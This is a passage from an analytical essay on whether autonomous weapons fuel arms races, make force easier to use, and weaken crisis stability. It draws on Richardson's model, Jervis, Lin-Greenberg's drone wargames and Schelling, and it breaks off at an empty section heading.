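Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the model's weaknesses. Its variables could stand for money, warships, warheads or even hostility, and the choice can change the result. Richardson tested the model on the spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth in spending as support. But spending would also grow exponentially if each country's own arms industry were pushing it up, or if both sides were reacting to a third country. Later studies found only limited evidence of stable reactions between rivals. India and Pakistan seemed to be a good example from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern then broke down, at about the time both went nuclear.

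The model also leaves out foresight. Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations are useful for working out what an argument implies, but nobody has measured k for autonomous weapons, and the numbers above are only illustrations.

### The argument that autonomy strengthens the reaction

The case that autonomy raises k has four premises:

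1. When a rival gets faster weapons, a state becomes less safe.
2. Nobody can observe the software inside a rival's weapons, so planners assume the worst.
3. The best answer to weapons that act at machine speed is more autonomy.
4. When both sides respond in this way, neither gains an advantage.

Autonomous weapons might create a security dilemma between rivals. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* calls the likely result an "arms race in speed". In the paper, Scharre borrows the idea from biology, where foxes evolve to run faster, rabbits do too, and the foxes catch about as many rabbits as before. Such a race might not show up in military budgets, because two armies could keep their spending the same while handing more and more decisions to machines.

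### Whether faster weapons make a rival less safe

A faster weapon is a threat if it helps its owner attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

To judge whether offense or defense has the advantage, Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it can spend less, each response is smaller than the build-up that provoked it, and the race dies out. This is Richardson's model with k/a below 1. Critics complained that nobody could define or measure this balance. Glaser and Kaufmann replied in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defining it as the ratio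 of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces.

The war in Ukraine suggests that small drones favour the defence on land for now. Drones make it very dangerous to gather vehicles for an assault, and Russia took only about 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025. Long-range drones seem to favour the attacker, because a country can't put air defences around every refinery. But most drones at the front still have human pilots, and early judgments like these have often been wrong. In 1914, European leaders expected quick victories, but their armies ended up in trench warfare. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts thought that $20,000 missiles had made $500,000 tanks obsolete and restored the defence's advantage. Five years later, Jervis noted that closer study had cast doubt on this.

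The advantage may also change as forces grow, a possibility that Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied with a model of an invasion. Suppose a front has ten points where an attacker could break through, each with room for one brigade per side, and that every defending brigade can destroy two attacking ones. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If the two sides have equal forces, the results are:

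| Brigades on each side | Brigades that break through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

As forces grow, the attacker benefits at first because gaps in the line are easy to find, but the advantage later shifts to the defender, who can hold every point strongly enough.

Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping one missile, 20 out of 100 missiles get past 100 interceptors, and 200 out of 1,000 get past 1,000. The attacker keeps gaining as both sides grow, because if a defender tried to fill the air around a ship with missiles, some would hit each other. Drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so they might be able to fill that space. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it "plausible but far from certain" that very large numbers of drones will favour the defence. They add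 that the result matters less if guns or other weapons do most of the defending.

If that is right, growing swarms would alarm rivals most in the early years, when both sides still have too few drones to cover everything they want to protect. Each side's reaction to the other's drones would weaken as the numbers rose. Richardson's model can't represent this because it treats k, the strength of that reaction, as constant.

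A technology that favours attack could make war more likely without making an arms race worse. In the model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024), states are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then need large forces to deter each other. When attack has an overwhelming advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper.

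Autonomous weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. A drone that hunts tanks can protect a trench or clear the way for an invasion with the same software. Jervis thought the most dangerous situation was when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell it apart from defence. But range and location do give some clues. A ship's anti-missile gun doesn't threaten anyone on land, and a drone with a range of ten kilometres can't cross the Taiwan Strait. The claim that faster weapons make rivals less safe is therefore much stronger for long-range loitering munitions than for close-in defences.

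### What planners assume about software they cannot see

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later led the Pentagon office that revised Directive 3000.09, discussed hidden capabilities in the 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, an introduction to a talk on the subject, highlights two traits of autonomous weapons, higher speed and less human control. Horowitz argued that rivals will find it hard to judge how far the other side has advanced on either, and that this uncertainty could contribute to an arms race. Altmann and Sauer add that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may look identical.

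Assuming the worst can turn a limited buildup into an unlimited one. Suppose a planner counts 1,000 enemy drones and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they have a working autonomous mode, which would make each worth three ordinary drones. On average the force is worth 1,400 ordinary drones, but a cautious planner prepares for 3,000. If both sides have a k of 0.1 for ordinary drones and react to the average, their effective k is 0.14 and arms settle at about 17. If they react to the worst case, their effective k is 0.3 and arms grow without limit.

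States have sometimes built weapons because they feared that rivals were hiding theirs. In the late 1950s American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". By 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful. Satellites can't photograph software, so a similar mistake about autonomy could last longer. But the United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it knew there was no gap, which suggests that fear of hidden weapons was not the only cause of the build-up.

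Planners don't always assume the worst, and some evidence about autonomy is visible. Rivals can watch test flights and count airframes, and they can take wreckage apart, as Ukrainian investigators did with the Molniya. Governments can also choose to show what they have. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, argues that rivals are unsure how others will use military AI and how powerful it will become, and that public demonstrations can reduce the uncertainty about its use. Meserole's example is a Chinese navy test with more than 50 drones. Such demonstrations do less to reduce uncertainty about future progress, and a government can stage them to make its weapons look better than they are.

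Greater openness might not slow a race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models competition over a dangerous new technology. It finds that when states learn each other's capabilities, they can take more care if they are far apart but have more reason to rush if they are nearly level. Uncertainty about software probably does raise k when planners already distrust the rival, but saying that they must assume the worst seems too strong.

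### Whether speed calls for more autonomy

Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary until 2017, said that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only in areas that move faster than humans can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might put pressure on this policy. On another occasion he asked how the Pentagon should respond if a rival's machines turned out to make faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

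Faster decisions help most when machines fight machines. Suppose two groups of 20 drones detect each other at a distance of two kilometres and each flies toward the other at 30 metres per second. They meet in 33 seconds. An operator assigning all 20 targets would have less than two seconds for each, so the side that left the choice to software would have a real advantage. Against a parked fuel truck, the same operator could take a minute and lose nothing. Fights between machines will become more common as both sides buy more machines.

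American and Chinese military writers often treat speed as decisive. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, published by a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, attributes the advantage to networks that "compress decision timelines" rather than to any particular missile or drone. Chen Hanghui of an army command college in Nanjing wrote in 2016 that humans would become unable to keep up with the changing battlefield and would have to hand most decisions to machines. Some Chinese writers call this point a battlefield "singularity", the term that gave Elsa Kania's 2017 study its title. Kania also quotes a more cautious view from Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who then directed the Chinese military's science and technology commission and expected the highest form of intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine.

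These writings are evidence of what officers believe, but they don't establish what wins battles. Even so, the belief may be self-fulfilling. If American planners expect China to hand decisions to machines, and Chinese planners expect the same of the United States, each side has a reason to do it first.

Speed can also be less useful than it appears. A swarm that reacts to decoys in milliseconds will waste its ammunition just as fast. A slower opponent can hide, spread out, dig in or put up nets without making fast decisions. Scharre thinks that people and machines working together would make the best decisions with current technology, which implies that full autonomy is worthwhile only when there is no time for a person to take part.

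### Jammers and interceptors

If a state can answer a rival's drones without building similar drones, the chain of reactions may stop. Altmann and Sauer's 2017 list of countermeasures included radio jammers, lasers, microwaves, nets, fences and trained hunting birds. Jammers are less likely to stop the chain than nets or fences, because jamming makes onboard guidance more attractive.

Cheap interceptor drones are more promising, depending on what they have to stop. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and hits half the time, each successful interception costs $6,000 on average.

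| Attacking drone | Defence | Defender's cost per dollar of drones destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 long-range drone | Interceptor drones | $0.17 |
| $35,000 long-range drone | One $4 million Patriot missile | $114 |
| $500 FPV drone | Interceptor drones | $12 |

By Jervis's test, interceptors give the defender a large advantage over long-range drones, although using them against small FPV drones is wasteful. The figures don't include the value of what the defender is protecting, which can make even a Patriot missile worth firing, or account for drones that arrive where there are no interceptors.

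Many interceptors need some autonomy because a pilot has little time to steer one small aircraft into another. A short-range interceptor that chooses its own targets in the air threatens the other side's drones but not its cities, so the need for speed can lead to more autonomy without causing a race. More than a quarter of the drone money in the Pentagon's 2027 request was for various defences, so a good part of the American response might cause little alarm. The distinction between defensive and offensive weapons isn't always clear, though, since an engineer could give an interceptor a different warhead and aim it at a truck.

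### Slow armies

Armed forces often take years to adopt new technology, so they may not react strongly to a rival's. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that militaries are conservative about new capabilities because they want their systems to work. New technologies tend to go through a period of hype, when people trust them too much, and then a "trust gap", when people trust them too little. The article is mainly about nuclear systems, where caution ought to be greatest, and Horowitz says there is still little evidence about how militaries will behave.

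In Richardson's model, slowing both countries equally delays the outcome of an arms race but doesn't change it. If both do everything at half speed, the coefficients k, a and g all halve. Arms levels that would have settled at 20 still settle at 20, and levels that would have grown without limit still do, but more slowly. The delay helps if governments use it to find out that a rival's weapons are less impressive than they feared. It could also make matters worse, because an army might distrust its own software while believing exaggerated claims about the enemy's.

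Armies can also adopt new technology quickly when they have to. Russia and Ukraine have sometimes answered each other's drones and jammers within weeks, while the US Replicator program missed its target in peacetime. So slow adoption is a fairly good reason to doubt that the United States and China will race at full speed now, but it would be a much weaker one during a crisis or a long war.

### Whether neither side gains

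The final premise is that competition leaves both states worse off. A state may see no obvious harm in making a rival less safe if the rival can't respond. The harm comes when the rival does respond and both end up with costlier or more dangerous forces and no better position. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany became interested in gas partly because it feared French work on it. Both sides then used it, and soldiers suffered more without either army gaining much. Autonomy could have a similar result if both sides gave up human control to keep pace with each other.

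Whether a state gains from racing depends partly on how long its lead would last. Altmann and Sauer expect leads to be short because software is easy to copy or steal and many of the necessary parts are already on sale. They see this mainly as a danger, since the weapons would spread to many states and armed groups. Short leads could also calm a race between major powers, because an advantage that disappears in a year justifies less spending and risk. But a state that fears war within that year may still care a great deal about falling behind.

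By contrast, the Chinese scholar Feng Shuai, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, argued in a 2018 article on international relations in the age of AI that the technology would widen the gap between strong and weak states, because strong states have more of the data, computing power and skilled people it needs. Smith mentions a related idea from economists, that if a military technology brings increasing returns, the leader pulls further ahead and weaker rivals turn to other methods, such as terrorism. Altmann and Sauer are probably closer to the truth about cheap drones, but Feng's argument fits software that depends on scarce battlefield footage or advanced chips. A race in that sort of software might have a winner, which would make the premise false and give each side more reason to compete.

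### When racing is the better choice

Even a government that understands the trap may have good reasons to build. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that arming can be rational even if the rival will arm in response, because the alternative may be worse. This depends a lot on what the rival wants. Restraint could benefit both sides if the rival only wants to be safe, but it may invite an attack if the rival wants territory. Jervis also warned against seeing the security dilemma everywhere. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances who could be satisfied, partly because they thought the First World War had been an avoidable mistake.

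For autonomous weapons, this matters most in Taiwan. Thousands of short-range drones and drone boats could greatly increase China's losses in an invasion across the strait, but they would be of little use for attacking the Chinese mainland. By Jervis's standards, they are about as defensive as a weapon can be. China would still have a reason to react, because it claims Taiwan and wants to keep the option of taking it by force. The drones could therefore both prevent a war and speed up a Chinese build-up, and Taipei and Washington might reasonably accept that trade-off.

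## Whether fewer soldiers at risk makes force easier to use

Autonomous weapons could make war more likely even without an arms race, because an attacker who uses them can expect to lose fewer soldiers. In 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues made this argument in roughly four steps:

1. Autonomous weapons will replace soldiers in many combat roles.
2. Leaders pay a lower political price for a war when fewer of their own soldiers die.
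3. Leaders will therefore use force more often.
4. When major powers use force against each other, small clashes can grow into larger wars.

Against a much weaker country, the first three steps are enough to cause harm. Voters in the stronger country would have less reason to oppose an invasion, and the defenders might turn to terrorism or assassination because they couldn't deter the invasion by killing enemy soldiers.

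Many objections to autonomous weapons depend on the weapons making mistakes. This one assumes that they kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider optimistic. They argue that force becomes easier to use as the weapons improve, even if civilian deaths fall, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers.

The argument also applies to remotely piloted drones, which keep their pilots equally safe, and nearly all the evidence comes from those drones. Autonomy could extend the effect because an army would no longer need a pilot for every machine.

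So far drones have mostly fought alongside soldiers instead of replacing them. Ukraine's attack near Lyptsi, which used robots and no infantry, was an exception. Western governments put Russia's losses at more than a million dead and wounded, and the Kremlin has kept fighting, so the second step seems weaker for Russia than for a democracy. But after an unpopular call-up in 2022, the Kremlin switched to paying volunteers large bonuses, which suggests it also sees some political risk in casualties.

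### Casualties and public opinion

Americans prefer wars that put fewer Americans at risk. In a September 2014 poll about the Islamic State, 71 percent favoured air strikes in Iraq and 39 percent favoured sending ground troops. In a June 2014 poll, 56 percent favoured drone strikes and 43 percent favoured strikes by crewed aircraft. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke 2018) points out that such polls don't show why people have these preferences. People might like drones because they protect pilots, or because they seem more accurate.

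In survey experiments by Walsh and Schulzke, participants read one of several mock news stories about a planned American attack. The stories differed only in whether the attacker was a drone, a piloted aircraft or a ground force. Both Democrats and Republicans supported using drones more than ground troops, largely because they expected fewer American deaths. The effect was moderate, about as large as that of telling people that an attack would probably succeed. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that it was probably too small to greatly change how often wars happen.

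In one of the experiments, drones were no more popular than piloted aircraft. This weakens the argument, because major powers already do much of their fighting from the air. Replacing a bomber crew with software may change public opinion much less than replacing an infantry division would.

Another experiment tested for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. Participants considered a risky mission when peaceful options were available, and drones did not make them more willing to attack.

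Even the moderate effect may come partly from other things people infer from the choice of weapon. Someone who reads that a mission will use drones may guess, for example, that the area is too dangerous for troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, removed the basis for such guesses by telling participants that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. Support was then the same for drones and ground troops. In real wars, though, leaders choose the weapons and voters draw conclusions from the choice, so the earlier result may be the better guide to politics.

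All these experiments measure opinion about a planned attack. In Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, American support fell over years as deaths mounted. Support might last longer in a war without those deaths, so drones could do more to prolong wars than to start them. A survey can't reproduce a ten-year war in which no American soldiers die.

Some public reactions work against the use of force. When Walsh and Schulzke led participants to expect an accurate weapon, they expressed more regret about the same number of civilian deaths. In a 2020–21 survey cited by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, about 61 percent of adults across 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons. This opposition may change. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the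 wrong target affected support in similar ways in all four countries, though Chinese participants were the most supportive overall.

### What leaders have done with drones

Leaders can use force without waiting for public approval, so their behaviour is better evidence than surveys. According to *How Will Trump Wage War?* (Political Violence at a Glance), the United States carried out around 50 drone strikes under George W. Bush and more than 500 under Barack Obama. The article attributes the difference to Obama's greater aversion to risk. It draws on *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2017), which estimated each president's willingness to take risks by analysing his language.

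Obama did not necessarily use ten times as much force as Bush. Some drone strikes replaced attacks that Bush might have made with crewed aircraft, and Obama had many more armed drones. Walsh and Schulzke also note that the number of strikes rose sharply in 2008, while Bush was still president. But neither president seems likely to have ordered hundreds of ground raids into Pakistan, so drones probably did increase the total use of force. These strikes were against militants who had no air defences, so they are a poor guide to how the United States would treat China.

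The absence of soldiers has also weakened a legal limit on American presidents. A 1973 law requires them to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration kept attacking Libya past the deadline, arguing that the operation didn't count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in November 2025 about its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. An official said drones had carried out most of the strikes from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. These two cases are perhaps the best evidence for the third step, and they don't depend on public opinion.

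Drones can also encourage war by improving the chance of winning. *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics*, an essay in Al Majalla, says armed drones played a dominant role in four recent wars, including the one in 2020 over Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory disputed by Armenia and Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan won that war with the help of Turkish and Israeli drones, but about 2,900 of its soldiers died. The prospect of winning probably mattered more to its leaders than avoiding casualties.

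### Wargames about a lost aircraft

If leaders do use force more often, the danger depends on whether the resulting clashes escalate. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reservist, thinks clashes involving drones are less likely to escalate. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

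The two incidents differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg (2022) set up a fairer comparison in *Wargame of Drones*. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played the staff of an American air operations centre during a crisis between two fictional countries, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan. Katunia had just shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan.

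| Response | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Military recovery mission | 1 (only "if easy") | 2 |
| Only non-violent measures, such as protests or a show of force | 4 | 0 |

If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams proposing strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. The discussions also differed in tone. An officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Players who had lost a drone made jokes, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill.

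Seven teams is a very small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. They preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

These results are fairly convincing evidence of how American officers would react to losing one unarmed drone. Civilian leaders or Chinese or Russian officers might react differently. The games also had no live opponent to respond to a team's plan. Lin-Greenberg adds that repeated losses could bring a stronger response, and that in another wargame players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones in the first place.

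The main limitation is that the games dealt with the side that loses a machine. An autonomous weapon may also kill people, and the victims' government then has as much reason for anger as it would after any other attack. Iran-backed militias attacked American forces in the Middle East more than 150 times from October 2023, and the United States responded with occasional strikes. But after a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, the United States hit more than 85 targets.

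Autonomy might even strengthen the reaction. In other research by Lin-Greenberg, described in a profile by Shulman, security experts were more likely to retaliate when a rival's AI had killed their troops by mistake than when a human analyst had made the error. Lin-Greenberg suspects they resented the rival for leaving a life-or-death decision to a machine.

### More clashes, each less dangerous

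Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones make leaders more willing to use force. In a February 2026 talk reported by Vercesi (2026), he set this moral hazard against an "escalation control effect", in which losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. His 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to spread.

Whether drones make a large war more or less likely depends on how much they increase the number of clashes and how much they reduce the danger of each one. Suppose two rivals have ten clashes a year, each with a 1 percent chance of growing into a war. The chance of war is then about 10 percent a year. If drones triple the number of clashes and halve the danger of each, the chance rises to 14 percent. If they triple the number but cut the danger of each to a fifth, it falls to 6 percent. Nobody has measured either effect between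 major powers, so the wargames support the direction of Lin-Greenberg's claim about escalation but don't show whether the overall chance of war rises or falls.

One argument is that drones can limit escalation by giving leaders options besides giving in or going to war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American naval drone worth about $130 million. President Trump said that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. Lin-Greenberg says that drones add "rungs" to the escalation ladder, the range of steps between a protest and a full war. These extra steps let a government escalate more slowly, but they can also make each step feel small.

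### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India attacked sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, mainly with weapons fired from crewed jets. Pakistan shot down some of the jets. Over the next few days, both countries sent large numbers of drones across the border. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 in one night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones. On 10 May, India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, Pakistan struck back, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire.

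Indian officials identified some of the Pakistani drones as Turkish Songars, which are remotely piloted. India used the Harop, which succeeded the Harpy and can home in on a radar by itself or let an operator choose the target on a screen. The mode India used is not publicly known.

Drones didn't make India willing to strike, since it had sent crewed jets after a similar attack in 2019, when Pakistan captured one of its pilots. In 2025 hundreds of drones crossed the border and no single loss caused a separate crisis, which fits Lin-Greenberg's theory. But the drones didn't keep the fighting small for long. India used some of them against air defence radars, and destroying radars makes later missile strikes easier, so the drone attacks may have led to the next stage of escalation.

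### Drones over NATO territory

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several. Ten days later, three crewed Russian jets spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. NATO fighters intercepted them but didn't fire. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* treats this contrast as typical of how governments respond to drones and crewed aircraft. That same month, however, Romanian pilots tracked a Russian drone and didn't fire.

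Many of the drones in Poland were Gerberas, cheap decoys that usually follow a route programmed before launch, so they were neither remotely piloted in the ordinary sense nor autonomous weapons. Russia denied intending to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course. Such excuses are easier to make for a drone than for three jets flying together, and they can help both sides avoid a fight. They also let a government test its neighbour's defences repeatedly at little risk.

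An autonomous weapon has no crew, so a government would probably respond to losing one with the same restraint it shows after losing a drone. Drone losses are much weaker evidence of what a government would do if a rival's autonomous weapon chose a target in that government's territory and killed people there. The rival could blame the software, and the government would have to decide whether to believe that explanation.

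### What machines can signal

Soldiers can show commitment because their government would find it hard to ignore their deaths. During the Cold War, a few thousand American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack. But their deaths would have put great pressure on Washington to fight, and Moscow knew it. A battalion of robots in the same place would show less commitment, because Washington could lose it without going to war. If machines replace such troops, a rival may doubt the commitment and take a risk it would otherwise avoid.

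Rivals may also interpret the same move differently. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that states have been so secretive about their armed drones that it is unclear whether they would agree on what using one in a crisis means. For example, one government might send a drone to avoid provoking its rival, but the rival might conclude that the government was afraid to send a pilot.

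The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that armed drones can make a country's threat to "stay the course" more credible, because a country that can keep fighting without losing soldiers has less reason to give up (*Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, Stanford FSI). Zegart was mainly considering countries with armed drones facing countries without them. Between major powers that both have drones, this advantage would largely cancel out.

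The signalling problem also matters less when machines can do the fighting. Thousands of drones near Taiwan might deter an invasion by threatening to sink the ships, regardless of whether they signal American resolve. And soldiers who serve mainly as a signal may not deter much. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in 2021 that small "tripwire" forces often fail to deter attacks because they can't prevent a quick victory.

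### Keeping people on the battlefield

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want armies to use autonomous weapons only where they also have a meaningful human presence. Under their proposal, governments would not field combat units made up entirely of machines, and manufacturers would not design weapons for places without friendly troops. Keeping soldiers at risk would preserve a political deterrent to war, and the soldiers could also witness and report what the machines did.

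An unusual strength of the proposal is that it doesn't require anyone to measure how autonomous a weapon is. But it asks governments to expose soldiers to avoidable danger, partly so that voters will object if soldiers die, and few elected leaders could defend that to a soldier's family. An attack on the machines may also kill the soldiers accompanying them, and Lin-Greenberg found that every team that lost a crew wanted to strike back. The rule might therefore make clashes less frequent but more dangerous.

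It is also unclear what presence would mean for a submarine drone or a loitering munition 200 kilometres behind the front. Cruise missiles already strike places where the attacker has no troops, and a rule that exempted them would mostly lead governments to switch from one remote weapon to another. The proposal makes more sense for occupied territory, where soldiers deal with civilians every day and a force of machines would leave few witnesses.

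Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that fully autonomous forces might become necessary if an aggressive power built its own and nothing else, including nuclear deterrence, could counter them. They consider this far from certain. The exception is narrow, but a government that assumes the worst about its rival's software could easily convince itself that the exception applies.

Other measures could provide some of the same benefits without putting anyone in danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also call for detailed public reports on where the weapons operate and what they do, and for independent observers in command centres. In the United States, Congress could define "hostilities" to include attacks by uncrewed weapons, so that a president would need its approval to continue a long campaign even if no American was at risk.

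## Crisis stability and the incentive to strike first

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. Without it, a government can want peace, expect heavy losses in a war, and still attack because it thinks its rival is about to. Crisis stability removes the pressure to attack quickly but, as Horowitz points out, it doesn't rule out war, since a government may still decide that its core interests are worth fighting for.

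### When fear is enough to start a war

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of the pressure to strike first in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, a homeowner hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, the homeowner may think that the burglar thinks so, and either may fire in what feels like self-defence.

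Suppose peace costs a country 0, striking first costs it 4, and suffering the first strike costs it 10. Let p be the chance, in its own estimate, that the rival will attack. Striking costs 4 whatever the rival had in mind, while waiting costs 10p on average. Striking is therefore the better choice when p is above 4/10, or 40 percent. In general:

threshold = cost of striking first / cost of suffering the first strike

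| Cost of striking first | Cost of suffering the first strike | Chance of attack above which striking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40% |
| 2 | 14 | 14% |
| 5 | 6 | 83% |

When surprise gives a large advantage, as in the second row, a modest suspicion that the other side will attack is enough reason to strike first, but a country that gains little by going first, as in the third row, should wait unless it is nearly certain that an attack is coming.

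Schelling found that mutual fear of attack does not build on itself until two calculating governments are driven to strike. Suppose each side knows there is a 20 percent chance that the other will attack for no good reason. If each would strike first only when the chance of being attacked exceeded 40 percent, both wait, and thinking about the other's fears gives neither a further reason to strike. But if one side's threshold is only 14 percent, it will strike, and the other, seeing this coming, will try to strike before it. Because one vulnerable side is enough to make both dangerous, Schelling concluded that a country can gain by improving its enemy's warning system, even at its own expense.

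Fears build up if people are nervous or warning systems are imperfect. A government that feels more threatened may accept weaker evidence of an incoming attack before it responds. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to accept weaker evidence too. Suppose each side starts with a 5 percent chance of attacking by mistake and adds half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. The chances settle at 10 percent each. If each side adds 0.9 points instead, they settle at 50 percent, which is above the first threshold in the table.

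Real leaders have more choices than striking or waiting. They can also move their forces, put them on alert or telephone the other government. Perhaps for this reason, preemptive wars are rare. Dan Reiter found only three among the wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Striking first clearly helped Israel in 1967, when its jets destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft in a day, mostly on the ground.

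### Whether swarms reward the first mover

Altmann and Sauer argued in 2017 that autonomous weapons would strengthen the incentive to attack first in conflicts where both sides have them. Such weapons keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, they can be cheap, and swarms of them can attack from many directions at once, which makes defence especially hard. They grant that none of these features would be radically new by itself, but they think the combination would give each side a strong reason to strike first.

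Safety and cheapness make it easier to go to war, but they don't in themselves make it better to strike first. If using machines halves both figures in the first row of the table, from 4 and 10 to 2 and 5, the threshold stays at 40 percent. So the argument depends on the swarms. Swarms that are hard to stop are good for a first strike, but they are equally hard to stop when the other side retaliates with its own. The incentive to strike first depends on whether the strike would destroy the other side's drones before they take off.

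Suppose each side has 1,000 drones. An attacker can burn down a depot with 20 of them. Trucks are harder to find, so the attacker locates only half of them. It sends two drones at each truck it finds and destroys the truck three times in four.

| Where the victim keeps its drones | Drones the attacker uses | Drones it destroys | Attacker has left | Victim has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 depots with 100 each | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
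| 100 trucks with 10 each | 100 | 375 | 900 | 625 |
| 500 trucks with 2 each | 500 | 375 | 500 | 625 |

Striking first wins outright if the other side keeps its weapons in depots, but leaves the attacker weaker than its victim if those weapons are spread across 500 trucks. Cold War planners worried about missiles with several warheads for a similar reason, since one attacking warhead could destroy all the warheads on a missile.

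Larger forces can also make a crisis more stable. Schelling observed that the risk of surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missile numbers. If each missile destroys one enemy missile 80 percent of the time, a country with 20 missiles has 4 left after an equal rival strikes first, and a country with 200 has 40 left. If retaliation takes 10 missiles, only the larger force can deter an attack. Far more countries can afford spare drones than could afford that many spare missiles.

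A swarm can threaten only forces within its range, and a long flight gives the defender time to react. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes most of an hour to cross the Taiwan Strait. Planting drones near the target in advance avoids both problems. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* describes how Israel attacked Iran this way in June 2025, the same month Ukraine used the method against Russia.

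Dependence on networks also rewards striking first. An enemy can disable a thousand drones by destroying the few radars, satellites or control stations they all rely on. Iran targeted such a weak point in March 2026, when its drones attacked an air base in Jordan that housed an American missile-defence radar. The radar is mounted on trailers but can't operate while moving, according to The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. Drones that can navigate and find targets on their own are less vulnerable to this kind of attack.

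Altmann and Sauer are probably right that swarms create an incentive to strike first when they share a few bases, ships or radars. This is probably not true of drones that an army has spread over hundreds of trucks and that can fight without a central link. The autonomy Altmann and Sauer fear helps make such a force hard to disarm. But major powers will also keep expensive aircraft and ships for decades, and the aircraft might not survive a first strike even if the drones on both sides would.

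### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

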